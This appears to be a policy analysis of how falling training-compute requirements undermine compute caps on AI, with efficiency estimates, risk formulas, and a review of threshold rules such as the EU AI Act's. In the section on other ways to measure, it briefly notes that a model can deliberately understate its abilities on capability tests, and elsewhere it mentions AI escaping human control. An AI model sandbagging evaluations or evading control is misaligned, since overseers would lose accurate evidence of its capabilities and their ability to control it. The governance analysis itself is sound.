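Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released 7.5 months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP and scored higher on the index. That is an elevenfold reduction in training compute, equivalent to about 46-fold per year. The newer model generated about seven times as many tokens, but it has only 3 billion active parameters, so it used less than a third as much inference compute in FLOP. The pretrained versions of the two models were also very close in ability, so the reduction does not come only from longer reasoning.

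#### Objections to the method

Unusual models can distort the lines. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to score 45, using an enormous amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less. That difference is too large to come from a week of improvement in methods. In response, Scher removed both Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which critics also considered inefficient. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44.

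Errors in the compute estimates are harder to deal with because the method always selects the model with the lowest estimate, so one that is much too low can set the trend. An early version of the analysis gave a rate of 200 because of a few such errors, which Scher then corrected. Missing models can also affect the trend. OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, so o1 is not on any line, although it might have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute.

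Newer models may also score well because developers trained them for these tests, or because the questions leaked into their training data. Scher accepts that this is an important limitation. The index also favours recent models because it includes agent tasks that few developers trained for in 2023. He replies that people now care about those tasks, which makes the index useful for predicting how much compute it will take to match today's models. It is less useful for estimating the compute needed for a fixed skill.

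The analysis scores reasoning models at their highest effort and does not count their inference compute. Part of the apparent reduction in training compute therefore comes from using more compute when the model runs. Scher replies that inference for a single task usually costs little, though this is less true of difficult tasks. The cost of running models at a fixed level of performance falls more slowly, by about 5 to 10 times per year, and he treats this as a small reason to lower his estimate.

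The lines already include the gains from reasoning training, longer thinking and distillation, so multiplying their slope by those gains would count them twice.

Scher's own estimate for the coming year was 20, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. In 2026 Anson Ho guessed 10 for all training, including post-training, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. He based this on the published estimates and on individual comparisons, such as that of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which gives a rate of 2 to 5. He warned that his guess might change from day to day.

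| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study by Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Mostly pretraining | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison | Mostly pretraining | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, median line | Pretraining and post-training, 2023–2025 | 16 times | None given |
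| Scher, weighted average | Pretraining and post-training, 2023–2025 | 57 times | None given |
| Scher's own estimate | The year after December 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| Anson Ho's guess | All training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

These rates soon lead to large differences in the compute needed. A thousandfold fall takes more than six years if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, three years at a factor of 10, and just over two years at a factor of 20.

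AI could also change how fast the compute needed falls by doing more of the research itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether this could make AI progress accelerate without more compute or more human researchers. Progress accelerated in 49 percent of simulations, and uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress affected the results more than all the other inputs combined. The model leaves out limits on the compute available for training or experiments, so its results are weak evidence of how fast progress would be under a compute cap.

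### What happened to Scher's prediction

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later a model could score 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much. His 80 percent interval ran from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A critic who thought his method overstated progress still predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

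Nobody can settle the prediction as written because Artificial Analysis changed the index. According to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, version 4.0 lowered the top score from 73 to about 50. Later versions were harder still. A small Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored 43 on version 4.0, according to Doubleword, a company that runs AI models for customers. It scored 18.2 on version 4.3. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis gave more weight to agent tasks. In August, the highest score was 63, so no model had reached 65 on the version then in use.

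Epoch AI's own index can be used instead. It gives a score of 144 to both DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Alibaba released five months after the DeepSeek model. Qwen 3.5 Flash has 3 billion active parameters, so by the 6ND rule its training compute would match Scher's central prediction if it trained on about 11 trillion tokens, and would fall within his interval at anything up to about 100 trillion.

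DeepSeek trained its 2026 models on 33 to 45 trillion tokens. If Alibaba used 40 trillion for Qwen 3.5 Flash, pretraining took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a fifth of the figure for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. That fall took five months, which is equivalent to about 60-fold per year. If Alibaba used 80 trillion tokens, the rate would be only about 11-fold per year.

On this evidence, the compute needed had probably fallen into Scher's interval by February 2026, seven months early. It is unknown whether it reached his central figure by September. Small models kept improving, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 6 points higher on version 4.0 than the similar Qwen3.5 model.

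Models with the same average score can still differ in particular abilities. In *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), Artificial Analysis reports that Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at medium effort on the overall index, but scored −42 to GPT-5's −10 on a test that rewards factual knowledge and penalises made-up answers. Small models may therefore take much longer to catch up in dangerous abilities that depend on obscure facts.

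Total parameter counts can make catch-up look faster than it is, because training compute depends on how many parameters are active for each token. Willison (2026) called Qwen 3.8 27B "truly astonishing" for scoring within a point of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.7 trillion parameters, about 60 times as many. V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of them for each token, while Qwen uses all 27 billion of its own. If both models trained on the same amount of text, Qwen took about half as much compute to train.

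### Progress that depends on scale

Some of the measured progress may come from larger training runs rather than new methods. In an example from Byrnes, developers switch from the LSTM to the Transformer in 2018, when the Transformer is N times as efficient, and then change only the size of their training runs. If the Transformer is 10N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2025, the usual statistics will show a further tenfold improvement in methods, even though the methods have not changed since 2018.

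Gundlach and colleagues found that scale-dependent gains could explain much of the historical trend. They estimated a 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, including a factor of 352 from the switch to the Transformer and a factor of 3.7 from a better balance between model size and data. Both factors depend on scale, and together they make up 88 percent of the total in orders of magnitude. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period might be only about 20-fold.

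The choice of baseline can even determine whether there is any progress. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers becomes about 63 percent more efficient per year relative to LSTMs, but shows no growth relative to ordinary Transformers of the same size, because it is always about twice as efficient as they are.

These results rely on extrapolating from very small models and omit post-training and most changes in data. If they hold, a cap would slow the fall in danger-onset compute, because developers could no longer get the extra gains that come with larger runs. They would also find it harder to discover methods that work only at a large scale. But a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is far above the scale of these experiments, and developers would keep the full benefit the Transformer gives at that size.

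*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason to expect a cap to slow progress less. Developers may have found methods that favour large scales because they were planning larger runs. Under a cap, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that work best just below it, so the past split between the two kinds of progress may not predict the future one well.

Some improvements already work at small scales. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, combined three of them in a model with 165 million parameters and measured a gain of about 3.5x. Josephson expects hardware limits to slow progress but not stop it. Progress could also come in jumps. A new design as important as the Transformer could lower the danger-onset compute more than years of small refinements.

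### Better data

Anson Ho doubts that new algorithms alone can explain the fast estimates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10x per year implies that efficiency improved about a million-fold between them. The designs of the two models do not seem different enough to explain that.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better training data explains most of the improvement. Developers once trained on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter the text heavily, pay experts to write examples of the tasks they want a model to do well, and use existing models to generate more. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, a training data supplier, had more than $1 billion in revenue, which fits Millidge's argument.

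In Patel and Han's experiment, the gain from data was more than three times the gain from methods, which supports Millidge. They used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. They compared only datasets of public web text, so their result probably leaves out much of the benefit of expert examples and generated text.

Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large models. Bad text takes up a small model's limited capacity, while a large model has room to learn more from all of its data. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same text many times. They add that better methods may have helped mainly by making large training runs possible, which they could not show with their small models.

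Byrnes reaches a similar split from a different example. Nanochat, a small model from 2026, matches GPT-2 at about one six-hundredth of the cost. Byrnes guesses that better data accounts for a factor of 8, better algorithms for a factor of 5, and cheaper hardware and more efficient use of it for the remaining factor of 15. On these guesses, data and algorithms together reduced the FLOP needed by a factor of 40 in seven years, or about 1.7 per year. That is close to Patel and Han's 1.57 and well below the other published estimates. Neither figure includes the gains from reasoning training.

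If data explains most of the progress, a cap on training compute will do less to slow it. Developers can filter text, hire experts and write new problems without a large training run, and this data can improve models of any size. Anson Ho notes that models improved in the year before his article even though training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. But filtering the same web pages will eventually stop helping, and developers can use text generated by stronger models only if someone has trained those models.

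### Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier

Catch-up progress reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, while frontier progress lets developers reach new abilities with less compute than older methods would have needed. Frontier progress is much harder to measure because nobody trains an enormous model with outdated methods to see what it can do.

Catch-up is probably faster than progress at the frontier, because developers who follow can train on the leading model's outputs (distillation), copy published methods and work towards a goal they know is possible. Developers may also have wasted a lot of compute on the first model to reach a given level. Distillation does little for progress at the frontier, where there is no better model to learn from.

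Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effects of compute, release date and developer on scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Over the period, improvements shared by all developers had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5, or by about 3.5 per year, while the compute of the best-scoring models grew about 5,000-fold. Compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of those models' performance.

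The result was very different for a low score that models had already reached in January 2023. Among major developers, the least compute needed for that score fell 50-fold over two years, or about 7-fold a year. With smaller developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold, or about 90-fold a year. The larger drop may partly reflect distillation, narrow training for the test or errors in the compute estimates. The data end before most of the growth in reinforcement learning, so the share of frontier progress that comes from compute may have fallen since.

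Until someone builds the first dangerous system, progress at the frontier determines how fast the danger-onset compute falls, because developers have no dangerous model to distil from and no proven method to copy. Applying Scher's rate of 20 to this period would probably exaggerate the fall. Once a dangerous system exists, catch-up progress determines the rate, and the compute needed to build another could fall several times faster.

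Catch-up still matters before then if a cap leaves stronger models in use. Suppose the best existing model is harmless and took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a cap limits new models to 10²⁴. At a catch-up rate of 20 times a year, new models could match the existing one in about a year and a half. After that they would have no better model to learn from, and would improve only at the slower rate of the frontier. Meanwhile, developers could keep improving the existing model through post-training, which would also give the smaller models a better model to learn from.

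How quickly others caught up with the first dangerous system would also depend on what its developer revealed. If the developer kept its methods secret and did not let outsiders collect large numbers of the system's answers, others would lose the two most direct ways to catch up, though they would still benefit from general improvements in data and methods.

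## Whether a danger estimate in training FLOP stays valid

An estimate that AI becomes dangerous at 10²⁶ training FLOP will soon be out of date if better methods lower the compute needed for a capability every year. The estimate also depends on how much compute people use to run the model and how hard they work to draw out its best performance (elicitation). Someone setting a cap on training compute needs to know what the estimate assumes about these conditions.

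### The estimate as a function of its conditions

Each gain divides the training compute needed by some factor. In logarithms, dividing becomes subtracting, so the danger-onset compute D is

log₁₀ D = log₁₀ D₀ − g × t − h − e

D₀ is the danger-onset compute at a reference date, with ordinary inference and ordinary elicitation. The savings g, h and e are in orders of magnitude:

- g is the yearly fall from better methods, and t is the number of years since the reference date.
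- h is the saving from using more inference compute than usual.
- e is the saving from better elicitation than usual, such as a stronger scaffold or more fine-tuning.

Nobody knows D₀, so suppose that it follows a bell curve over the exponent, with a median of M and a standard deviation of σ orders of magnitude. The chance that F FLOP or less is enough to build the dangerous system is then

P = Φ((log₁₀ F − log₁₀ M + g × t + h + e) / σ)

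In this example, which uses invented starting values, the median estimate of the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous is 10²⁶ FLOP, the standard deviation is one order of magnitude (narrower than the 1.5 used in the first section), and training compute is capped at 10²⁴ FLOP. The cap starts two standard deviations below the median, so the chance of danger below it is about 2 percent. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, the chance rises to about 15 percent after two years. If it falls by a factor of 10 each year, the median reaches the cap after two years and the chance is 50 percent.

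The table assumes the training compute needed falls threefold each year, but extra inference raises the risk immediately. At an exchange rate of 1.4, using 100 times as much inference reduces the training compute needed by about 1.4 orders of magnitude.

| Conditions | Median danger-onset compute (FLOP) | Chance of danger below 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Reference date, ordinary inference | 10²⁶ | 2% |
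| Two years later, ordinary inference | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 15% |
| Reference date, 100 times the inference | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 28% |
| Two years later, 100 times the inference | 4.1 × 10²³ | 65% |

The exchange rate between inference and pretraining compute is also uncertain. Ord thinks ten times more inference can be worth 3 to 10 times more pretraining, up to a plateau. Across that range, the 28 percent in the table could be anywhere from 15 to 50 percent.

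An expert who says only that danger begins at "about 10²⁶ FLOP" could have any of these conditions in mind, so a negotiator cannot tell whether a cap of 10²⁴ carries a 2 percent risk or a 65 percent one. Leaving out the conditions can also distort a survey. Suppose half of a panel assumes today's methods and the other half assumes the methods of two years from now, which are a hundred times better. Even if the panellists agree about the danger, their answers will centre on two figures a hundred times apart. Pooling them gives a standard deviation of 1.4 orders of magnitude instead of 1, and the extra spread comes only from the panellists interpreting the question differently. Cotra avoided part of this problem by tying her estimate to the algorithms of 2020.

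Subtracting the gains one by one assumes they don't overlap. Suppose better elicitation reduces the training compute needed in the last row of the table by another factor of 3. The total reduction is then almost 2.9 orders of magnitude, and the chance of danger below the cap is about 80 percent. If the combined gain is only 70 percent of that total, as in the pretraining experiments described earlier, the chance is about 50 percent. The yearly rate also has to come from comparisons at a fixed inference budget, and Scher's rate does not.

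### When the rate is uncertain too

Anson Ho's guess for Epoch AI was that the compute needed falls about tenfold per year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. In orders of magnitude, that is 1 per year with an interval of 0.3 to 1.7. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is about 0.55. After t years, the error in the rate has built up to 0.55 × t, and the total spread is

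σ(t) = √(1² + (0.55 × t)²)

After two years, the spread has grown from 1 order of magnitude to about 1.5. The next table shows the chance of danger below the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, with ordinary inference.

| Years since the estimate | Compute needed falls 3 times a year | Falls 10 times a year | Uncertain rate, centred on 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 6% | 16% | 19% |
| 2 | 15% | 50% | 50% |
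| 3 | 28% | 84% | 70% |

At two years, uncertainty about the rate does not change the chance that danger begins below 10²⁴ FLOP, because the median is exactly 10²⁴. It does raise the chance that danger begins below 10²³ FLOP, a supposedly safer limit, from 16 percent if the rate is known to be 10 to 25 percent if the rate is uncertain.

After about 22 months, uncertainty about the rate contributes more to the spread than uncertainty about the original danger threshold, D₀, so a better estimate of the rate would narrow the curve more. This assumes that the rate is unknown but constant. If each year's rate were independent of the last, fast and slow years would partly cancel, and the chance that the threshold is below 10²³ FLOP would be 21 percent. On the other hand, the published estimates collected by Epoch AI range from about 1.1 to 300 times per year with error bars included, much wider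 than Ho's interval.

Ho's guess is a rate of catch-up progress. Until somebody builds the first dangerous system, the threefold column may be the better guide, because its rate is close to the 3.5 times per year that Mertens and colleagues estimated for improvements shared by all developers.

The rate could also jump. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a speculative median guess of six orders of magnitude of software progress in the first year after AI fully automates research at an AI company. In the example, that would take the median from 10²⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP in one year, and no plausible cap on training would be low enough. The guess assumes that the company goes as fast as possible and has plenty of compute for experiments, conditions that a cap might prevent. But an AI that can automate AI research is one of the dangers a cap is meant to prevent, so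 a cap that failed to stop it would probably also fail to stop the dangers that followed.

### Why safety evidence expires

When a model passes a test for a dangerous capability, the result shows at most that its training compute is not enough with the methods, inference and elicitation used in the test. Suppose that evaluators test a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and correctly find it harmless. New models under a cap of 10²⁴ then have a margin of one order of magnitude, which better methods gradually use up:

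years covered = (log₁₀ tested compute − log₁₀ cap) / g

| Yearly fall in compute needed | How long the test covers new models at the cap |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 1 year |
| 50 times | 7 months |

If the evaluators missed a threefold improvement that better elicitation would have revealed, these periods are only about half as long.

The test still provides some evidence after its result expires. In the example, if the training compute needed for danger falls tenfold each year, the chance of danger below the cap after two years is 50 percent. Taking the test into account lowers that to 41 percent, because the test ruled out the bottom of the curve. That is still very weak reassurance compared with the day of the test, when the chance was zero.

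The tested model itself has no margin, because any improvement makes it perform like a model that nobody has tested. On the same invented curve, a threefold gain gives a 17 percent chance that it has become dangerous, and a tenfold gain gives 41 percent. It will probably improve more slowly than the overall rate, because it can benefit from better post-training, scaffolds and inference but not from better pretraining methods.

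A developer that keeps a model's weights (its parameters) private can retest the model and withdraw it if necessary. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend repeating evaluations periodically, and whenever an enhanced version amounts to a new model family, rather than testing every fine-tuned version, which would be impractical. Once the weights are public, anyone can apply newer methods to them and nobody can recall them, so if a later test showed that the model had become dangerous, little could be done about it.

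Even private weights are hard to get rid of. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and that ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips. A government could delete a model and still be unable to prove to a rival that no copies remained. He therefore counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if later modification could make it so. This definition is sensible, but applying it requires predicting what people will be able to do with a model years after its release. Barnett also warns that the point of no return may pass without a clear sign.

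### Is compute a stable enough guide?

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed threshold. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily scores among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. One model with 8 billion parameters easily outperformed BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion.

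These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because training compute depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters. A model with a twentieth of the parameters takes as much compute to train if its developer uses twenty times as much text. But the estimates of yearly progress, which do measure compute, support Hooker's general point.

Hooker also argues that nobody can predict which abilities appear at which scale. Scaling laws predict loss, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Performance at writing code has been fairly predictable over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but some other abilities have been erratic. In 2023 the US government set a lower reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without any obvious increase in danger, so Hooker suspects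 the threshold was too low.

Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They call compute a very crude proxy for risk because compute correlates only imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They still defend it as a first filter because a regulator can work out the compute before training starts, outsiders can check it without learning trade secrets, and a developer can't easily reduce it without making the model worse. Models above the threshold then go through proper tests to determine which safety measures they need. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise treats thresholds as a simple but imprecise way to choose models for closer attention.

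This is a good defence of a reporting threshold, but it is harder to apply to a ban. Heim and Koessler say that compute alone should generally not determine the final safety measures, and that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, all else equal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes the strictest requirement, a prohibition, at 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ that governments have used for reporting and testing.

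The disagreement is mostly about whether it is safe to train a model before testing it. If it is, it makes sense to use compute as a crude filter and follow it with good tests, while a ban based on compute would block many harmless models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that it is not safe, in which case regulators have to decide before training, when compute is one of the few things they can measure. Heim and Koessler partly allow for this view, since they would accept precautionary measures based on compute as long as regulators could lift them later.

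They recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning added at most 14 percent in the cases they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. That no longer holds for reasoning models such as Grok 4. They also expected that post-training would not let a model skip several generations of scaling, and suggested a buffer of roughly one order of magnitude for future gains. The early reasoning models are consistent with that expectation. If a GPT generation is a hundredfold increase in compute, their gain of about tenfold is half a generation on a log scale, though it is as large as the whole buffer.

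#### A stable order and a moving level

Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with more compute scored higher at every inference budget, and concluded that training thresholds remain useful. This is evidence that training compute ranks models well at any one time, which is enough for a filter meant to pick out the most capable models of the day. But a cap meant to keep every model harmless works only if a given amount of training compute keeps corresponding to the same level of ability. The ranking isn't evidence of this, and the same study found that scores for a given number of tokens kept rising from one half-year to the next.

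Among models below the frontier, training compute is only a rough guide even to which ones score higher. In data from Mertens and colleagues, it explains about 32 percent of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and it accounts for most of the performance only among the best-scoring ones. After allowing for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th percentile, and 186 times as much on a set of maths problems.

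Such large differences matter because the danger-onset compute is the *least* compute that would be enough, so it depends on the most efficient developers. If efficiency is distributed symmetrically around the median on a logarithmic scale, a model at the 90th percentile is about six times as efficient as a typical one, and an estimate based on typical models would be about 0.8 orders of magnitude too high. The true error may be smaller, since some models probably look efficient only because their developers tuned them for the kind of test used.

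#### Holding the methods still

Barnett agrees that training compute thresholds become less effective over time, so he would restrict the research that causes this. His plan covers research that increases general AI capabilities and research on distributed training, which makes it possible to split a large run among small, unmonitored clusters. He thinks governments would probably need some such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months.

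The restrictions reduce g in the formula. If they stopped all progress, the chance of danger below the cap in the example would stay at 2 percent. If they only slowed progress from tenfold to about threefold a year, the median would take about four years to reach the cap instead of two. Partial success therefore gives governments more time, and how much that helps depends on how quickly they use it.

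Restrictions on research would be harder to verify than a limit on FLOP. A state that refuses inspectors access to its military data centres may also refuse to open its secret research programmes, and researchers can move abroad. Barnett hopes that few enough people can advance the frontier to keep track of them, perhaps with regular interviews, but this would stop working if AI systems could do the research. If better data explains most of the progress, the restrictions would have to cover people who filter text and write practice problems, who far outnumber leading researchers.

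*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. As these numbers grow, a regulator with limited staff would want to raise a reporting threshold, even though better methods are a reason to lower it. Under a ban on training above a limit, the regulator would have no new models above the limit to examine, but each reduction in the limit would affect more developers.

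### Other ways to measure

Since training compute drifts, it is natural to look for a measure that drifts less. The alternatives tend to be harder to observe.

| Measure | Does the danger level stay the same? | Can outsiders observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No, it falls as methods improve | Fairly well, and before training |
| Total development compute | No, but it covers teachers and experiments | In part |
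| Training and inference compute together | No, but it covers heavier use | Training fairly well, inference poorly |
| Effective compute | Roughly, if the efficiency figure is right | Poorly, and only after training |
| Tested capability | Yes, but the tests go out of date | Only after training, and only as a lower bound |

Effective compute counts better methods towards each new model's total, so if danger began at 10²⁶ effective FLOP in the reference year, it would still begin at that level in later years. The uncertainty moves from the threshold to the measurement of how much methods have improved. Using Ho's interval, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP one year after the reference date could count as anything from 2 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP.

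Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation for now. Regulators would have to agree on a performance test and on when in development to run it. Publishing the result could also reveal how good a company's methods are, which might intensify competition. They think effective compute is better suited to developers' internal safety policies, and that a standard set of tests could eventually make it useful to regulators too.

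One can also infer little about what a system can do from its effective compute alone. Redwood Research guesses that an extra order of magnitude of effective compute could provide three times as many copies, running 1.25 times as fast, and a quality gain of a little more than one standard deviation among human professionals, with "huge error bars" on the quality gain. A developer could choose a different mix, so two systems with the same effective compute might pose quite different dangers.

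Total development compute would count everything that went into a model, including experiments, failed runs, generating training data and training any teacher model. For distilled models, it would include the teacher's compute, which the usual count leaves out, at least when the same company trains both models. But it would not include the compute others used to develop methods they then published, so the total at which a model becomes dangerous would keep falling. The total is also hard to trace. Hooker points out that developers often release models between stages of training and others then continue the work. It may be impossible to add up the compute from all of them, or to decide how to divide one experiment's compute among the ten models that benefited from it.

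A joint measure of training and inference compute would replace the single danger level with a curve along which more of one makes up for less of the other. This would remove the ambiguity about inference budgets, but the curve has a different slope for each kind of task and bends where extra inference stops helping. Inference is also easy to hide. The 10,000 answers from a 10²⁴ FLOP model discussed earlier take about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One Nvidia A100 chip running at its full rated speed does that much arithmetic in less than a day, although the model would need several such chips to fit in memory.

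Even training compute is harder to observe today than its defenders suggest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the EU, US and UK have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy when the data centre cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work. Ansari cites an estimate that counters built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of at least 400 before the counters were in place.

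Tested capability is closest to what people care about, and a capability test works regardless of how efficiently the model was trained. But the result comes after training, the developer or the model can deliberately understate the model's abilities, and later enhancements can make the result out of date. Tests also become less useful as models master them or learn the answers. In Heim and Koessler's rough ranking, capability tests need updating about as often as compute thresholds do.

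Hooker proposes combining several measures into a risk index and applying extra scrutiny to the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year. That threshold would adjust automatically and give regulators a steady amount of work. But it depends on how a model ranks against others, so it would flag the same share of models whether all were harmless or all were dangerous. It could help a regulator decide which models to inspect first, but it could not replace an estimate of the training compute at which models become dangerous.

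### Does the fall have a floor?

The compute needed can't fall tenfold a year forever. From 10²⁶ FLOP, it would reach a single operation in 26 years. A cap on training compute will keep working only if the fall stops above the cap.

One proposed limit on how far the dangerous level of training compute can fall is model size. Ruiloba Portilla cites Huang and colleagues, who found a critical size below which a model cannot learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks use up its capacity. If a dangerous skill is rare and complex, there may be a smallest model that can learn it. But a minimum model size sets a minimum training compute only if the model also needs a minimum amount of text, and better data keeps reducing that amount. A small model may also be able to look up facts it has no room to store.

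The training compute at which AI becomes dangerous may also fall more slowly over time because some gains shrink at smaller scales, as the Transformer's advantage did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. If most progress worked like this, each reduction would make the next one harder, though the pattern may not hold near a realistic cap on training compute.

Hooker expects the opposite. Current models need a great deal of compute to learn rare things, partly because training shows them every example equally often, and Hooker takes this as a sign that a very different design could be far more efficient. Any floor seen today might therefore apply only to the Transformer, and a later design could need less compute. The human brain does not provide a floor either, because a system does not need all of a person's abilities to be dangerous. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological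 tools typically take about 100 times less compute to train than general-purpose models.

According to Barnett, compute limits would become useless once a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. An A100, a data-centre chip, can do about 10²² FLOP in a year at full speed. Starting from a median of 10²⁶, the danger-onset compute would reach that level in four years if it fell tenfold each year, and in a little over eight if it fell threefold. Memory and other constraints would make it impractical to train a large model on one chip, but a few dozen chips would get around most of these constraints and still be very hard to detect.

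Better methods can only lower the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous, since published techniques remain available, but better defences can raise it. Heim and Koessler argue that algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how fast a threshold has to fall, because society may become better at coping with capable models. For example, if software makers fix security flaws faster, an attacker needs a more capable model to do the same damage. This seems more promising for cyberattacks than for an AI that escapes human control, where it is unclear what an adequate defence would be.

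Nobody has good evidence about where the floor is, but a danger-onset distribution can include it. If an expert gives a 20 percent chance that the floor for some capability lies above 10²⁴ FLOP, the chance of danger below a cap of 10²⁴ cannot exceed 80 percent, however long the cap lasts. Over the first two or three years, a floor that low affects the estimates much less than the yearly rate does.

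## How a compute cap can allow for later gains

To keep a cap effective as methods improve, governments could start with a lower cap, count more kinds of compute towards it, set separate limits on post-training and inference, lower the cap over time, or restrict research that would make a lower cap necessary.

### Leaving a margin

The simplest adjustment is to divide the estimated danger-onset compute by the gains expected before the next review. In the invented example from the previous section, the median danger-onset compute is 10²⁶ FLOP and the standard deviation is one order of magnitude. Suppose a government accepts a 5 percent chance of danger below the cap and will review the cap in three years.

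1. On the reference date, with ordinary inference, a cap of 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP carries a 5 percent chance of danger.
2. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, three years of progress reduce that cap to 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.
3. Allowing for 100 times the usual inference, at an exchange rate of 1.4, divides it by another 27, which gives 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

These gains probably overlap. If the combined gain is only 70 percent of the sum of the separate gains, measured in orders of magnitude, as in the pretraining experiments described earlier, the cap would be 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. That is still less than a tenth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. If the government reviewed the cap every year instead, the cap could start at about 10²³ FLOP, because the margin would have to cover only one year of progress.

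The yearly rate in this calculation has to exclude gains from longer thinking, or the third step will count them twice. Surveys can also lead to double counting. If an expert gives a low danger level because she expects methods to improve, her answer already includes a margin for those gains.

Evaluators use a similar buffer. They set their warning threshold somewhat below the dangerous level of ability, in case later post-training or a better scaffold improves the model. METR recommended such a margin after its 2024 experiments with GPT-4. This buffer can be smaller than the margin in a cap, because it covers improvements to a single model that evaluators have measured and can measure again. The margin in a cap also has to cover better pretraining, errors in converting gains into FLOP, and models that nobody has trained yet. Heim and Koessler suggested a buffer of about one order of magnitude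 for compute thresholds, which is half the margin in the three-year example.

A margin does not affect models that developers trained above the cap before it took effect. The margin also blocks a lot of harmless work if the danger level turns out to be high, which is a reason to look for adjustments aimed at particular gains.

### What counts towards a threshold

The EU and California use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. Neither bans large training runs, but a cap would need similar rules for counting compute.

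Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce any risks to the EU as a whole, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Regulators also use a much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that this is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

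The EU count covers much more than pretraining. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must also include fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic data (training material written by a model). Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds that the count for a distilled model includes the compute used to train the original. Including the original's compute corrects one of the largest omissions in the usual count, although a developer who distils from another company's model may not know how much compute that model took.

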